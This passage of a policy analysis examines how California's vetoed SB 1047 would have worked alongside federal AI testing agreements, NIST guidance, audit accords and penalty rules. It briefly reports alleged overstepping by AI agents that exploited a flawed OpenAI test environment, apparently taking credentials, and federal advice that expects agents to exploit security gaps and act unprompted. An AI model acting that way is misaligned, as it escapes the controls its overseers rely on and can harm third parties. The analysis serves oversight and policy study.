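The federal government has since obtained a promise of audits, separately from the testing agreements. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

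The accord had no dates until December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the resulting deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls.

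By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

These dates include no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company can keep its promise just by signing a contract. The auditor may also start work before the company has written the standards it is supposed to meet. Under SB 1047, the auditor would have measured the company against statutory duties, and the public would have seen at least a redacted report. The commitments Stan lists do not mention publication.

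If the six companies keep to the accord, all of them will have auditors a year before Illinois law requires its first audits. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord, although neither is known to have a testing agreement with CAISI. Microsoft has such an agreement but did not sign the accord.

### Lawsuits and penalties

Only the Attorney General could have sued to enforce SB 1047, except that employees who suffered retaliation could have asked a court for an injunction. The Attorney General could have sought injunctions, damages, punitive damages, legal costs and civil penalties.

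For a first violation, the largest penalties were capped at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for any later violation, at 30%. That cost was based on average market prices for cloud computing at the time of training. For a model that took $100 million of computing, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

The bill covered a model trained from scratch only if it cost over $100 million to train, so the penalty cap for a first violation would always have exceeded $10 million. The cap was less clear for a covered model created by fine-tuning. If a court counted only the cost of the fine-tuning, which might be just over $10 million, the cap for a first violation would be about $1 million.

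The formula would have given everyone a rough idea of the maximum penalty in advance. But training cost is a poor measure of the damage a model can do or the money it makes. A $10 million penalty is 2% of the $500 million in damage that the bill set as the threshold for certain critical harms, and a company facing close competition might accept it in return for an early release. Damages, including punitive damages, could have added much more after a catastrophe. The bill would also have voided contracts that shifted liability to customers. A company's affiliates could have been liable too if it had purposely and unreasonably arranged its corporate structure to avoid liability and this would have frustrated recovery.

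Auditors and operators of large computing clusters faced smaller penalties, up to $10 million in total for related violations. The operators had to collect identifying information from customers buying enough computing to train a covered model.

#### Action before harm

The percentage penalties would have applied only when a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that failed to send its statement of compliance would have faced a court order and perhaps the state's legal costs, but probably no fine. The same was true of a late incident report, unless the delay caused harm or created an imminent threat. This was the largest gap in the bill's enforcement, because the state would have depended on those documents to learn of danger early.

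The gap reflects a compromise over whether the state should act before anyone is hurt. Anthropic had objected to broad enforcement before harm occurred and preferred liability afterwards. The final text added a harm requirement for the percentage penalties, which the April draft lacked.

Under the April version of the bill, a court could have issued an injunction, such as an order to delete a model, only in response to harm or an imminent threat. The final text removed both the reference to deletion and that limit, so the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop a dangerous release in advance.

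Liability after the fact gives a company a reason to be careful and avoids arguments over speculative risks. It works less well for the largest disasters, because no company could pay for mass deaths and payment would not undo them. Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, similarly argued to Mission Local that national security depends on planning before an attack happens.

Early action is easier to defend when a violation is plain, such as when a company has no protocol or has hired no auditor, than when the state must use uncertain tests to persuade a judge that a model is too dangerous. A modest fixed fine for missing documents would have closed most of the enforcement gap without making courts decide whether a model is too dangerous.

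#### The case against OpenAI

California was able to sue over the Hugging Face incident without SB 1047. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September 2026 and then subpoenaed OpenAI. In November, Bonta sued under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, seeking an injunction and civil penalties.

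The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but used an environment with flaws that agents could exploit. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI says the models' actions were an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test. The claims have not yet been proved in court.

SB 1047 would have let Bonta demand OpenAI's full protocol without a subpoena. He could also have asked for a penalty based on the models' training costs, since stolen credentials might well count as misappropriated property.

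He would still have had to show that OpenAI violated one of the bill's duties. Most of those duties concerned critical harm, and this attack fell far short of that. The simplest way would have been to show that OpenAI's protocol promised a secure test environment and that OpenAI had not followed the protocol.

CAISI, which has no regulatory powers, has no comparable route to court.

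## How the bill's text dealt with federal guidance, contracts and testing

SB 1047 gave federal testers no role in enforcement, but several of its clauses tied state duties to federal guidance, contracts or law. None of these clauses mentioned testing agreements. The Assembly passed the final text a day before NIST announced its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Working out how federal testing would have affected a developer's duties in California requires applying clauses that the drafters wrote for other situations.

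The California Legislature included these links to the federal government:

| Clause | What it provided |
|---|---|
| 22603(i) | Developers had to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, NIST, GovOps and other reputable standard-setting bodies |
| 22604(b) | Operators of large computing clusters had to consider guidance from the institute, NIST and other such bodies |
| 11547.6(d) | GovOps had to take similar federal thresholds into account when it updated the bill's computing thresholds |
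| 11547.6(e) and (f) | GovOps had to make its audit rules and safety guidance consistent with guidance from the institute and NIST |
| 22603(j) | A developer's main duties gave way where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract |
| 22608 | The bill's duties added to those under other laws |
| 22609 | The bill did not apply where federal law preempted (displaced) it |

### The duty to consider guidance

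The bill did not define "consider". On an ordinary reading, a developer had to read and weigh the relevant guidance but could then choose another method. The bill's supporters took the same view in their *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, writing that developers "should consider" guidance.

The guidance could still have mattered in court. If NIST had recommended testing a model both with and without its safeguards, a developer that considered the recommendation, rejected it and tested only the finished product would have complied with Section 22603(i). But if the model later contributed to a disaster, the Attorney General could have asked why the developer rejected the recommendation. A sensible company would have recorded its reasons for departing from federal guidance.

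GovOps had less freedom. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, it had to issue guidance on preventing unreasonable risks and binding rules for audits. Both had to be, "at a minimum", consistent with guidance from the institute and NIST. GovOps could presumably have set stricter requirements than the federal guidance, as long as they did not contradict it. If NIST advised auditors to check a sample of test records, for example, GovOps could have required them to check every record, but it could not have told them to check none.

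GovOps' own safety guidance would probably have been voluntary. The bill allowed the guidance to contain "requirements", but Section 22603(i) only required developers to consider it.

### Lofgren's objection

In an August 2024 letter, Representative Zoe Lofgren objected that the bill relied on federal guidance that did not yet exist. She was nearly right about guidance on catastrophic misuse, because NIST had announced its first draft, AI 800-1, only 12 days before her letter. According to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024), the agency was accepting comments until 9 September, so the document was still a draft when the legislature voted.

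On the day it released its draft on misuse, NIST also published final versions of three other guidance documents, including one on applying its AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI. A month earlier, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) had concluded that the bill's risk assessments would "broadly align with national and international guidelines". The committee cannot have meant the misuse draft, which NIST had not yet released.

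Supporters could reply that the final bill required developers only to consider "applicable guidance", so a developer would not be in breach if none existed. This answers Lofgren's objection for developers, but it is a weaker answer for audits, because the state had to keep its binding rules consistent with federal work that might change or never be finished.

### NIST's unfinished guidance on misuse

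The institute released a second draft on 15 January 2025, after receiving comments from more than 70 experts. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the main additions, including appendices on testing methods, chemical and biological risks, and hacking. Five days after the release, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which the draft cited as one of its authorities.

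The comment period ended on 15 March 2025, but NIST does not appear to have published a final version. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), updated in March 2026, is the latest public source on the draft's status and describes the draft as an active initiative as of August 2025.

The draft would still have been useful to a developer trying to comply with SB 1047. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers list "threat profiles" before training. Each profile covers who might misuse the model, what harm they might do, what steps they would have to take and which of those steps the model could help with. The developer forecasts the new model's abilities from those of similar models already in use. It then tests the trained model, taking into account that real attackers may have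 more time and money than the testers.

The draft and the bill were especially similar on record-keeping. The institute recommended describing each evaluation in enough detail to reproduce it, and SB 1047 required much the same.

The draft and SB 1047 covered different harms. The draft concerns deliberate misuse and expressly leaves out accidental harms, so it would not have helped with serious damage done by models acting with little human oversight, which the bill covered. Unlike SB 1047, it covers sexual images of children and of adults who have not consented.

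SB 1047 and the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidance also differed over how to judge how much a new model adds to a risk. The draft advised developers to measure this against the tools attackers already have, including existing AI models. SB 1047 made no allowance for help that a competitor's covered model already gave, so a developer that followed the federal draft could still have been sued in California.

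Neither the bill nor the draft specifies how much risk is acceptable. The draft advises developers to consider their own risk tolerance, which "may reflect legal and regulatory obligations". A developer using NIST's guidance to find out what California meant by reasonable care would therefore have had to refer back to California law.

### Dependence on a changing federal programme

SB 1047 named the US AI Safety Institute, which the government has since renamed twice. A court would probably have treated the renamed center as the same body. The bill also named NIST, which the center is part of, so the name change alone would have caused little trouble.

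Changes in the federal guidance could have done more damage. If the federal government had withdrawn a document, GovOps could have written its own rules on that subject, but without the federal expertise the bill's sponsors were counting on. If a new administration had issued weaker guidance, GovOps could not have contradicted it, even if California's legislators thought it unsafe. The damage would have been limited, because federal guidance could not have removed the duties that the bill itself imposed on developers.

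In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. Unlike AI 800-1, it covers the danger of AI agents taking significant actions that nobody instructed them to take. The agencies advise developers to limit agents' access to the internet, to expect agents to find and exploit security mistakes, and to notify the government of incidents.

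SB 1047 would have required developers to consider these practices. NIST, NSA and CISA define an incident much more broadly than the bill did, because an agent's actions can qualify even if they affect no one outside the company and do not increase the risk of a catastrophe. The agencies also want developers to set criteria for near-misses. A developer following the guidance would therefore have tracked many events that it did not have to report to California.

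Other guidance would have come too late for the state's first deadline. On 24 November NIST released a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring the extra ability that people gain from using a model. The draft is open for comment until 22 February, seven weeks after GovOps would have had to issue its own guidance. Earlier in November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed sharing incident information and dividing responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

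It is also uncertain who will write federal guidance in future. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. ABC News reported in November that the head of NIST was also the center's acting director. The bill required GovOps to keep its rules consistent only with guidance from the institute and NIST, so the requirement would not have covered guidance issued by the White House.

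#### Thresholds

GovOps would have had a different problem with the computing thresholds, because it had to take into account similar thresholds in federal law, guidance or regulations. In 2024 the obvious one was the figure in Executive Order 14110, which was later revoked. The federal threshold of 2026, under Executive Order 14409, is classified and measures hacking ability instead of computing power. GovOps could not have taken it into account without access to it, and even with access could not have easily converted it into an amount of computing.

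AI 800-1 would not have helped GovOps set the computing threshold that SB 1047 required, either. Its second draft criticizes that kind of threshold, warning that the amount of computing used to build a model has an "uncertain relationship" to the model's capabilities.

### Was a testing memorandum a federal contract?

Section 22603(j) would have mattered to a developer whose agreement with federal testers limited what it could show others. Its exception applied only to "a contract with a federal government entity". Whether a memorandum of understanding is a contract depends more on its terms than its title. Courts generally look for an intention to be bound, an exchange of something of value, and an official with authority to commit the government.

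A typical memorandum, taken as a whole, is probably not a contract, though this conclusion is tentative because the texts are secret. The 2024 memoranda involved an exchange, since the companies provided access to their models and the institute provided its findings. But parties usually choose a memorandum when they do not intend to be bound, and NIST stressed the flexibility of the agreements it announced in May 2026.

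A confidentiality clause might be binding even if the rest of the memorandum is not, because companies rarely hand over an unreleased product without an enforceable promise of secrecy. But such promises mostly stop the government from revealing the company's secrets, so the company could still show its own information to a state auditor. A strict conflict would arise only if the company had also promised to keep the government's tests or findings secret.

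Even then, the exception would have excused very little. It applied to "products or services", which suggests the drafters were thinking of sales to the government, such as a model built for the Pentagon. The California Legislature also stated that the duties continued to apply to any use of a model that was not the subject of a federal contract. Because a testing agreement covers only testing, a developer that later released the same model to the public would have owed California every duty connected with that release.

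Whether the testing agreement was a contract would have mattered most in an audit. An auditor might have asked to see federal findings that the developer had promised to keep secret. If the promise was part of a contract, the developer could lawfully have withheld the findings. If it was not, the developer would have had to break either state law or its promise to the federal government. No court would normally enforce such a promise, but breaking it could have ended the cooperation.

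#### Cumulative duties and preemption

Under Section 22608, the bill's duties applied in addition to those under other laws. Federal testing of a model would not have excused its developer from doing its own assessment. No other clause gave developers credit for taking part in federal testing, though some later laws give credit for meeting federal requirements.

Section 22609 mostly restated the rule that valid federal law overrides state law. It would have applied to a federal statute on classified information, but not to a voluntary memorandum, which is not law. Even a binding federal order would often have been compatible with the bill. For example, when the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend two models in June 2026, complying would not have violated SB 1047, because the bill did not require anyone to keep a model on sale.

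### Federal testing as "reasonable evaluation"

Giving a model to federal testers would probably not have counted as releasing it. The pre-release duties, the ban on unreasonable risk and the 30-day deadline for the statement of compliance would have applied only if a developer released a model or used it for something other than training, "reasonable evaluation" or legal compliance.

Testing by a government laboratory fits the bill's exception for evaluation, and confidential access is neither commercial nor public use. The opposite reading would have produced the circular result Anthropic warned about in July 2024, in which no outsider could test a model until someone had tested it.

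The developer's safety and security protocol would still have had to govern any outside access, including access for federal testers. This would have been especially important for copies with their safeguards removed, which are more dangerous if stolen. The duty to report incidents had no exception for evaluation, so the developer would probably also have had to report a theft from a federal laboratory, although it might not have heard about the theft quickly.

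NIST says the 2026 agreements give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and of international competition. Evaluators can pursue those aims by testing the model, so the exception should still apply. It would not apply if an agency began to use the model for its ordinary work, such as searching its own networks for flaws.

It also would not cover the "trusted partners" who get early access under Executive Order 14409. A bank that uses a model to find weaknesses in its own systems is putting the model to practical use. The developer would therefore have had to complete its state assessment before the bank received the model, even if the public release was weeks away.

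### A hypothetical model in 2026

The following timeline assumes that SB 1047 had become law and that a developer had a memorandum with CAISI. Under the bill and the public terms of the federal agreements, each side would have seen the following:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Attorney General sees | CAISI sees | Public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Developer publishes its protocol, and starts training a week later | Redacted protocol, or the full one on request | Redacted protocol | Redacted protocol |
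| 1 June | CAISI gets access to the trained model | Nothing | Model, with and without safeguards | Nothing |
| 22 June | CAISI reports two ways around the safeguards | Nothing | Its own findings | Nothing |
| 7 July | Ten banks start using the model to defend their networks | Nothing | What the developer chooses to share | Nothing |
| 21 July | Public release | The product | The product | The product |
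| 6 August | Statement of compliance is due | The statement | Nothing automatically | Perhaps the statement, through a records request |
| 15 September | Developer learns of an attack on a water company | A report by 18 September, if the attack is an AI safety incident | What the developer chooses to share | Nothing automatically |
| November | Auditor finishes the yearly audit | Redacted report, or the full one on request | Redacted report | Redacted report |

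In January, CAISI has not yet tested this model, but its findings on the developer's previous model might already matter. If CAISI found that a filter was easy to get around, and the new protocol relies on the same filter, the Attorney General could later cite the poor protocol as evidence that the developer did not take reasonable care.

The findings of 22 June would be the most important evidence. If the developer fixed the first flaw within four days and repeated the test, that would help to show reasonable care. Suppose the second flaw takes an expert several hours to exploit, so the developer leaves it until the next version.

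The developer must complete its own assessment, test records and safeguards by 7 July, when the banks start work. If CAISI had found no flaws, the developer could cite that in its favour, but it would be weak evidence because the federal testers warned in 2024 about how to read their results.

The statement is due by 6 August, 30 days after 7 July. If the officer who signs it relied on CAISI's work, the officer has to disclose that in the statement, and the Attorney General might then first learn that the federal government had tested the model. The officer could avoid this disclosure by relying only on the company's own tests.

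In September, criminals use the second flaw to get help with an attack on a water company, causing $3 million of damage. The developer learns of this at 9 a.m. on 15 September. If the failed safeguards demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, the developer must tell the Attorney General by 9 a.m. on 18 September. The damage falls far short of a critical harm, but a court could still decide that the developer had not taken reasonable care to prevent one.

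CAISI's warning would then count against the developer, because it would show that the company knew about the flaw before release. It would not settle the case, because the developer might have recorded a good reason for waiting, or comparable companies might have left similar flaws unfixed. The Attorney General would probably have to get the warning from the developer, since a state court generally cannot force a federal agency to hand over records or let its staff testify.

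The auditor would want to see the same warning in November because it helps show whether the developer followed its protocol. GovOps' audit rules are not due until January, so the auditor might have to work without them.

A developer that volunteered for federal testing could therefore have created evidence against itself. Some companies might have asked CAISI for spoken feedback only, or declined testing altogether. But avoiding outside tests would also have been legally risky, because a developer that didn't investigate its model thoroughly enough would have had a weaker case that it took reasonable care. The bill gave careful developers a reason to take part if they were willing to act on the results.

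### Secret results and state records

Classified testing would have been the hardest part of the federal programme to reconcile with SB 1047. The bill required developers to keep records detailed enough for their tests to be replicated, which a developer cannot do if the government keeps the test questions secret.

The bill required developers to make these records only "as and when reasonably possible", which left them some room. They could also have based the assessment on their own tests and used the classified results as an additional check. Either course would probably have been lawful, but the state's evidence might then have left out the best tests of how much a model could help with nuclear weapons or military hacking.

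Classified findings would have caused a further problem if they ended up in the protocol or the audit report. A developer could redact the public copies, but the Attorney General had a right to the full versions, and the bill made no exception for classified material. Federal secrecy law would have had to override that right through the preemption clause. The bill also did not provide for state lawyers to get security clearances or read such material in a secure place.

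The U.S. AI Safety Institute's second draft of AI 800-1 suggested narrower disclosure than the bill did. It said developers might share sensitive documentation only with "appropriate national security authorities", which hardly describes a state Attorney General. If NIST had finalized this advice, GovOps would have had to decide whether audit rules giving auditors full access were still consistent with it.

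The legislature could have avoided much of this difficulty by asking developers to disclose whether federal testers had examined a model, when, and whether any serious problem was unresolved at release. The Attorney General did not need to know the classified questions to learn whether a developer had ignored a serious warning. Developers could usually have answered without revealing how the tests worked, although federal officials might still have objected if the existence of a problem was itself classified.

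## Whether the two sets of expectations duplicated or contradicted each other

In August 2024, the people arguing over SB 1047 mostly disagreed about which government should deal with catastrophic risks from AI, and said little about how the bill's clauses would work alongside federal testing. Some claimed that California's duties would repeat or fragment federal work, but they rarely said which duties they meant. Their claims have to be checked against the text of the bill and what is known of the agreements.

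### What companies and politicians wanted in 2024

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August, eight days before NIST announced the testing agreements. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should manage the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because its agencies, including the US AI Safety Institute, had the expertise. He wrote that states competing for scarce specialists would "dilute the already limited expertise" and make policy more fragmented. Kwon thought states should work on problems such as biased hiring and deepfakes, and help build data centres and power plants.

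Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar point when NIST announced the agreements. GZERO Media quotes him as writing that it was important for pre-release testing to happen "at the national level". The outlet took this as another rebuke to California, although the post it quotes doesn't mention the state.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, told the governor in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) that the bill's requirements were premature and "would duplicate the federal efforts". It did not specify which requirements or which efforts it meant.

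Wiener replied to OpenAI on the day of its letter. In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), published by his office, he agreed that Congress would ideally handle the issue but doubted that it would. He said California would have no data privacy law if it had waited for Congress. He argued that the bill asked large AI companies only to keep their promise to test their models for catastrophic risks. This was consistent with his description of the bill in February as a way to carry federal work forward in statute.

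Wiener was right that the companies had already promised testing, but they had not promised to hire yearly auditors or to report incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. His claim that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision was a slight exaggeration. Kwon objected to state enforcement and to the new Board of Frontier Models, though he did not argue that the required tests were unreasonable.

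Anthropic wrote to Newsom on the same day and took a position between the two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that catastrophic risks were related to national security and might in theory be best handled federally. But he thought serious misuse was possible within one to three years and worried that Congress would not act in time. He expected the institute to write non-binding guidance based on its work with Anthropic and other companies, and suggested that California could use that guidance in its own regulations.

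Anthropic was about to sign a federal testing agreement while suggesting that the state could turn what was learned from the testing into rules binding on Anthropic. It also thought that companies like itself could probably manage the burden of the amended bill. Anthropic already had a safety policy similar to the one the bill required, which would have kept its costs down. But it noted that OpenAI and Google had such policies too, so lower costs do not explain why it disagreed with OpenAI.

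### Did the companies sign to head off regulation?

The economist Brian Albrecht suggested that agreements like these are a standard response to expected regulation. If he is right, the threat of a law helped produce the voluntary cooperation. Albrecht did not say whether he meant SB 1047, a possible federal law or regulation in general.

The agreements had been in preparation for weeks before the bill passed. On 22 July 2024, Brian Schatz and four other US senators wrote to Altman after press reports about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. They asked whether OpenAI would commit to giving government agencies its next foundation model for pre-deployment testing, and requested answers by 13 August (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024).

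VentureBeat reported that Kwon's reply listed a partnership with the institute among OpenAI's safety measures. Altman then announced that the company was working with the institute on an early-access agreement. CDO Magazine's *OpenAI to Collaborate with US AI Safety Institute for Safety Testing* (2024) reported the announcement on 2 August, almost four weeks before the Assembly voted on SB 1047.

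This timing shows that OpenAI was also under pressure from Washington, but it doesn't rule out a connection with the bill. California's Senate had passed an earlier version in May, so OpenAI already had good reason to expect a state law.

OpenAI was also trying to influence federal legislation. In the week of Altman's announcement, it endorsed three Senate bills, one of which would have given the institute the backing of Congress. According to Maginative's *OpenAI to Provide Government with Early Access to Next Foundation Model* (2024), the endorsements led some observers to ask whether the company was trying to shape federal policy. OpenAI spent $800,000 on lobbying in the first half of 2024, up from $260,000 in all of 2023, which is about six times the previous rate. It may have wanted influence and also believed that federal experts were the best people to test its models.

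Companies' positions on SB 1047 give little support to the idea that they signed the voluntary testing agreements to defeat the bill. The positions below come from Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

| | Signed a federal agreement in August 2024 | Had not signed one |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed SB 1047 | OpenAI | Google, Meta |
| Cautiously supported it | Anthropic | Elon Musk, owner of xAI |

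Five companies are too few to prove much, and a company could support a bill in public while hoping that voluntary testing would make a stricter one less likely. But both signatories kept working with the federal testers long after the veto removed the threat of SB 1047. OpenAI also had a similar arrangement with the British government, according to VentureBeat. Expected regulation may well have encouraged the agreements, but no public evidence shows that SB 1047 caused them.

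### Would developers have done the same work twice?

The bill would have required some repetition, since federal testing did not excuse a developer from making its own assessment of the same dangers.

The extra work for the developer would probably have been modest. Federal testers designed and ran their own tests, so the developer mainly had to provide access, answer questions and deal with any flaws the testers found. Developers with safety policies were already testing their own models. A second test by someone else is also useful because it can reveal a mistake in the first.

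SB 1047's more burdensome additions were the yearly audit, the signed statement of compliance and the incident reports. The public terms of the federal agreements included nothing similar, so these duties would not have repeated federal work, though a developer might reasonably have complained that they were expensive.

The Chamber's claim fits President Biden's executive order better than it fits the testing agreements. According to Inside Global Tech, SB 1047 used the same computing threshold as the order's rules on testing and reporting. A company could easily have written two long documents about the security and testing of the same model, one for the federal government and one for California.

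The two reporting requirements would have overlapped for less than three weeks, and only if the federal rules had been ready. California laws signed in September normally take effect on 1 January, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Chamber could not have known in August 2024 that the overlap would be so short.

#### Competition for experts

OpenAI's warning about scarce talent concerned a different kind of duplication, in which two governments need the same experts. The California Legislature reserved five seats on the nine-member Board of Frontier Models: one each for experts in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and two for academics who knew about AI. Board members could not have a financial interest in a company the board regulated, which would have ruled out many of the people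 who knew most about frontier models.

The bill's nine-member board would have taken few experts from Washington, and the bill did not set up a state testing laboratory. Private auditors would have hired away more. Every developer of a covered model would have needed an audit each year, and a good auditor would have needed staff who could tell a rigorous test of biological or hacking risks from a poor one. The institute was looking for people with the same skills, and audit firms could probably have paid them more.

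OpenAI was therefore right that the bill could have made experts harder to hire, though the company blamed state agencies rather than the audits. Any estimate of how much harder would be a guess. The demand for auditors might also have led more people to train for the work, which would have helped the institute after a few years.

### Could a developer have obeyed both?

SB 1047 did not forbid anything the federal agreements provided for, as NIST described them, and its exception for reasonable evaluation would probably have covered federal testing.

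The federal government also had little to enforce. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as non-binding. If a memorandum had conflicted with the bill, the company could probably have followed state law without breaching a contract, unless the conflict involved a binding confidentiality promise.

If the two governments had disagreed about a release, the developer could have followed the more cautious one. If the institute had asked for another month of testing, the developer could have agreed, because SB 1047 set no deadline for releasing a model. If a California court had blocked a release after the federal testers raised no concerns, the developer could have obeyed the court without breaking any known promise to the institute, since the public terms did not require a release either. Waiting would not have broken the law in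 either case, though the company might have lost customers.

Neither OpenAI nor the Chamber identified a federal requirement that a developer could meet only by violating the bill. Their complaint about a "patchwork" was mainly that many states might pass different laws. This was a reasonable concern, and New York and Illinois have since passed laws of their own. But if one state wants incident reports within 72 hours and another within 15 days, a developer can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours. The burden of a patchwork is usually the cost of tracking and meeting many requirements, which falls hardest on companies with few lawyers. OpenAI now presents state laws as a step towards a national standard, an approach Lehane calls "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*.

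A promise to keep federal findings secret from auditors or the Attorney General would be the most likely source of a real contradiction. The public terms show no conflict, but they can't rule one out without the text of the memoranda.

### Would they have applied different standards to the same model?

Only the bill set a standard for releasing a model. NIST did not mention a passing score when it announced the agreements, so strictly speaking a model could not have passed under one and failed under the other.

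The agreements and the bill would probably not have covered the same models in 2024 either. When Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, his office said that a model above the threshold would be "substantially more powerful than any system that exists today". Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, the two models in the institute's published tests, were therefore probably too small for the bill to cover. The overlap would have grown as developers trained larger models.

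A model covered by both a federal testing agreement and SB 1047 might have done well in federal tests without meeting the state standard. It could have violated the bill even if it did no worse in those tests than a competitor's covered model. The developer also could not have kept relying on a good federal result if users found a reliable way around the model's safeguards five months after the test.

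A worrying result in federal testing would not always have meant that a model was unlawful under SB 1047. The jailbreaks that worked against Sonnet, for example, would have mattered under the bill only if the model was able to cause or materially enable a critical harm. Weak safeguards on a model with limited abilities might not create an unreasonable risk of such harm.

Critics disagreed about whether the bill relied too much or too little on federal standards. Representative Lofgren objected that it required firms "to adhere to" federal guidance that did not exist. In *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply from Encode Justice, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, Gandhi answered that the bill did not make the guidance mandatory. He was right, but he presented NIST's July 2024 draft as released guidance without saying that it was a draft. OpenAI feared that state rules would fragment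 federal policy.

Satisfying both Lofgren and OpenAI would have been difficult. Requiring developers to follow federal guidance would have brought the two systems closer, but it would have made state law depend even more on an unfinished science. Requiring developers only to consider the guidance left room for the standards to differ. How much they differed would have depended on GovOps and the courts, which never had to decide the question.

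### Did the agreements make the bill unnecessary?

Altman's remark leads naturally to the argument that a state might have little to add if the federal government is already testing the most important models. The bill's main opponents did not make this argument outright. OpenAI and the Chamber wrote their letters before NIST announced the agreements, and Newsom did not mention the agreements in his veto message.

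The agreements covered only two companies, left out most of the bill's duties and gave the institute no power to stop a release. After the veto, Senator Scott Wiener made the broader point in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

Wiener overstated the effect of the veto when he said it left the companies facing no binding restrictions from US policymakers, because negligence and consumer protection law still applied to them. Anthropic had described SB 1047 as clarifying existing liability law, which implies that some was already in place.

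If the bill asked companies only to do what they had already promised, as he argued earlier, why was it needed? The best answer is that companies are most likely to break a promise when keeping it would hurt their business, for example when a competitor is about to launch a better model. A law would also apply to companies that had promised nothing. For a company that kept its promises anyway, the bill might have increased paperwork more than it improved safety.

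Experience since 2024 partly supports each side. OpenAI and Anthropic fixed serious flaws that government testers found, though no law required them to. But no known term of OpenAI's federal agreement required it to report the Hugging Face attack.

It is unknown whether SB 1047 would have produced better results. The bill might have made companies more careful, or less willing to show federal testers a model's faults. It would also have benefited from the agreements, since federal testers could have found risks that a developer had missed, a division of labour that Anthropic described.

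### How Newsom used the institute's work

Newsom (2024) accepted much more of the case for a state law than OpenAI did. In his veto message he agreed with Wiener that California could not afford to wait for a catastrophe. He wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that bad actors must face clear and enforceable consequences. He also rejected the view that California had no role in regulating risks to national security. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, but that it had to rest on evidence and science.

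Newsom cited the institute, which was developing guidance on national security risks, as an example of how experts were gathering that evidence. He also cited California's own agencies, which were analysing how AI might threaten the state's critical infrastructure. He did not suggest that taking part in federal testing should exempt a company from state duties.

In the message, Newsom therefore treats the institute's work as preparation for mandatory duties, at least in principle. His other actions that day support this reading. According to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), he asked the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and two other experts to help lead the state's work on guardrails for generative AI. He also ordered state agencies to expand their assessment of potential catastrophes.

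In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren welcomed the veto and said the issue should be handled at the federal level, where Congress and the administration were both "moving on AI governance". Her position is much closer than Newsom's to treating federal work as a substitute for state law. Newsom had called for evidence and expressly left open the possibility that California would act alone.

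His reasoning still had a serious weakness, because he did not say what evidence would be enough, who had to produce it or how long California should wait. The institute's guidance on misuse never got beyond a second draft, so a state waiting for the final version could not yet have acted. The institute's tests measured what models could do, so they could not show whether audits or incident reports made developers safer, which a legislature would need to know before requiring them. The bill itself would have produced some of the missing evidence through the test records and incident reports it required.

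Newsom also feared that SB 1047 would give the public a false sense of security, because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. Voluntary testing of two companies' models on secret terms carried the same risk. But his objection to the bill's scope was fair, since a small, specialised model might be more dangerous than a large general one, and federal testing would not have corrected the bill's definition of a covered model. Wiener complained that the governor's office should have raised its criticisms while there was still time to change the bill.

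Voluntary testing temporarily took the place of specific state duties. SB 1047's planning and reporting duties would normally have begun in January 2025, a year before SB 53 came into force. The bill's fines based on training costs would have applied only to violations from 1 January 2026. The veto therefore left California without these plans and reports for a year, but the state lost almost no time in which it could have imposed those fines.

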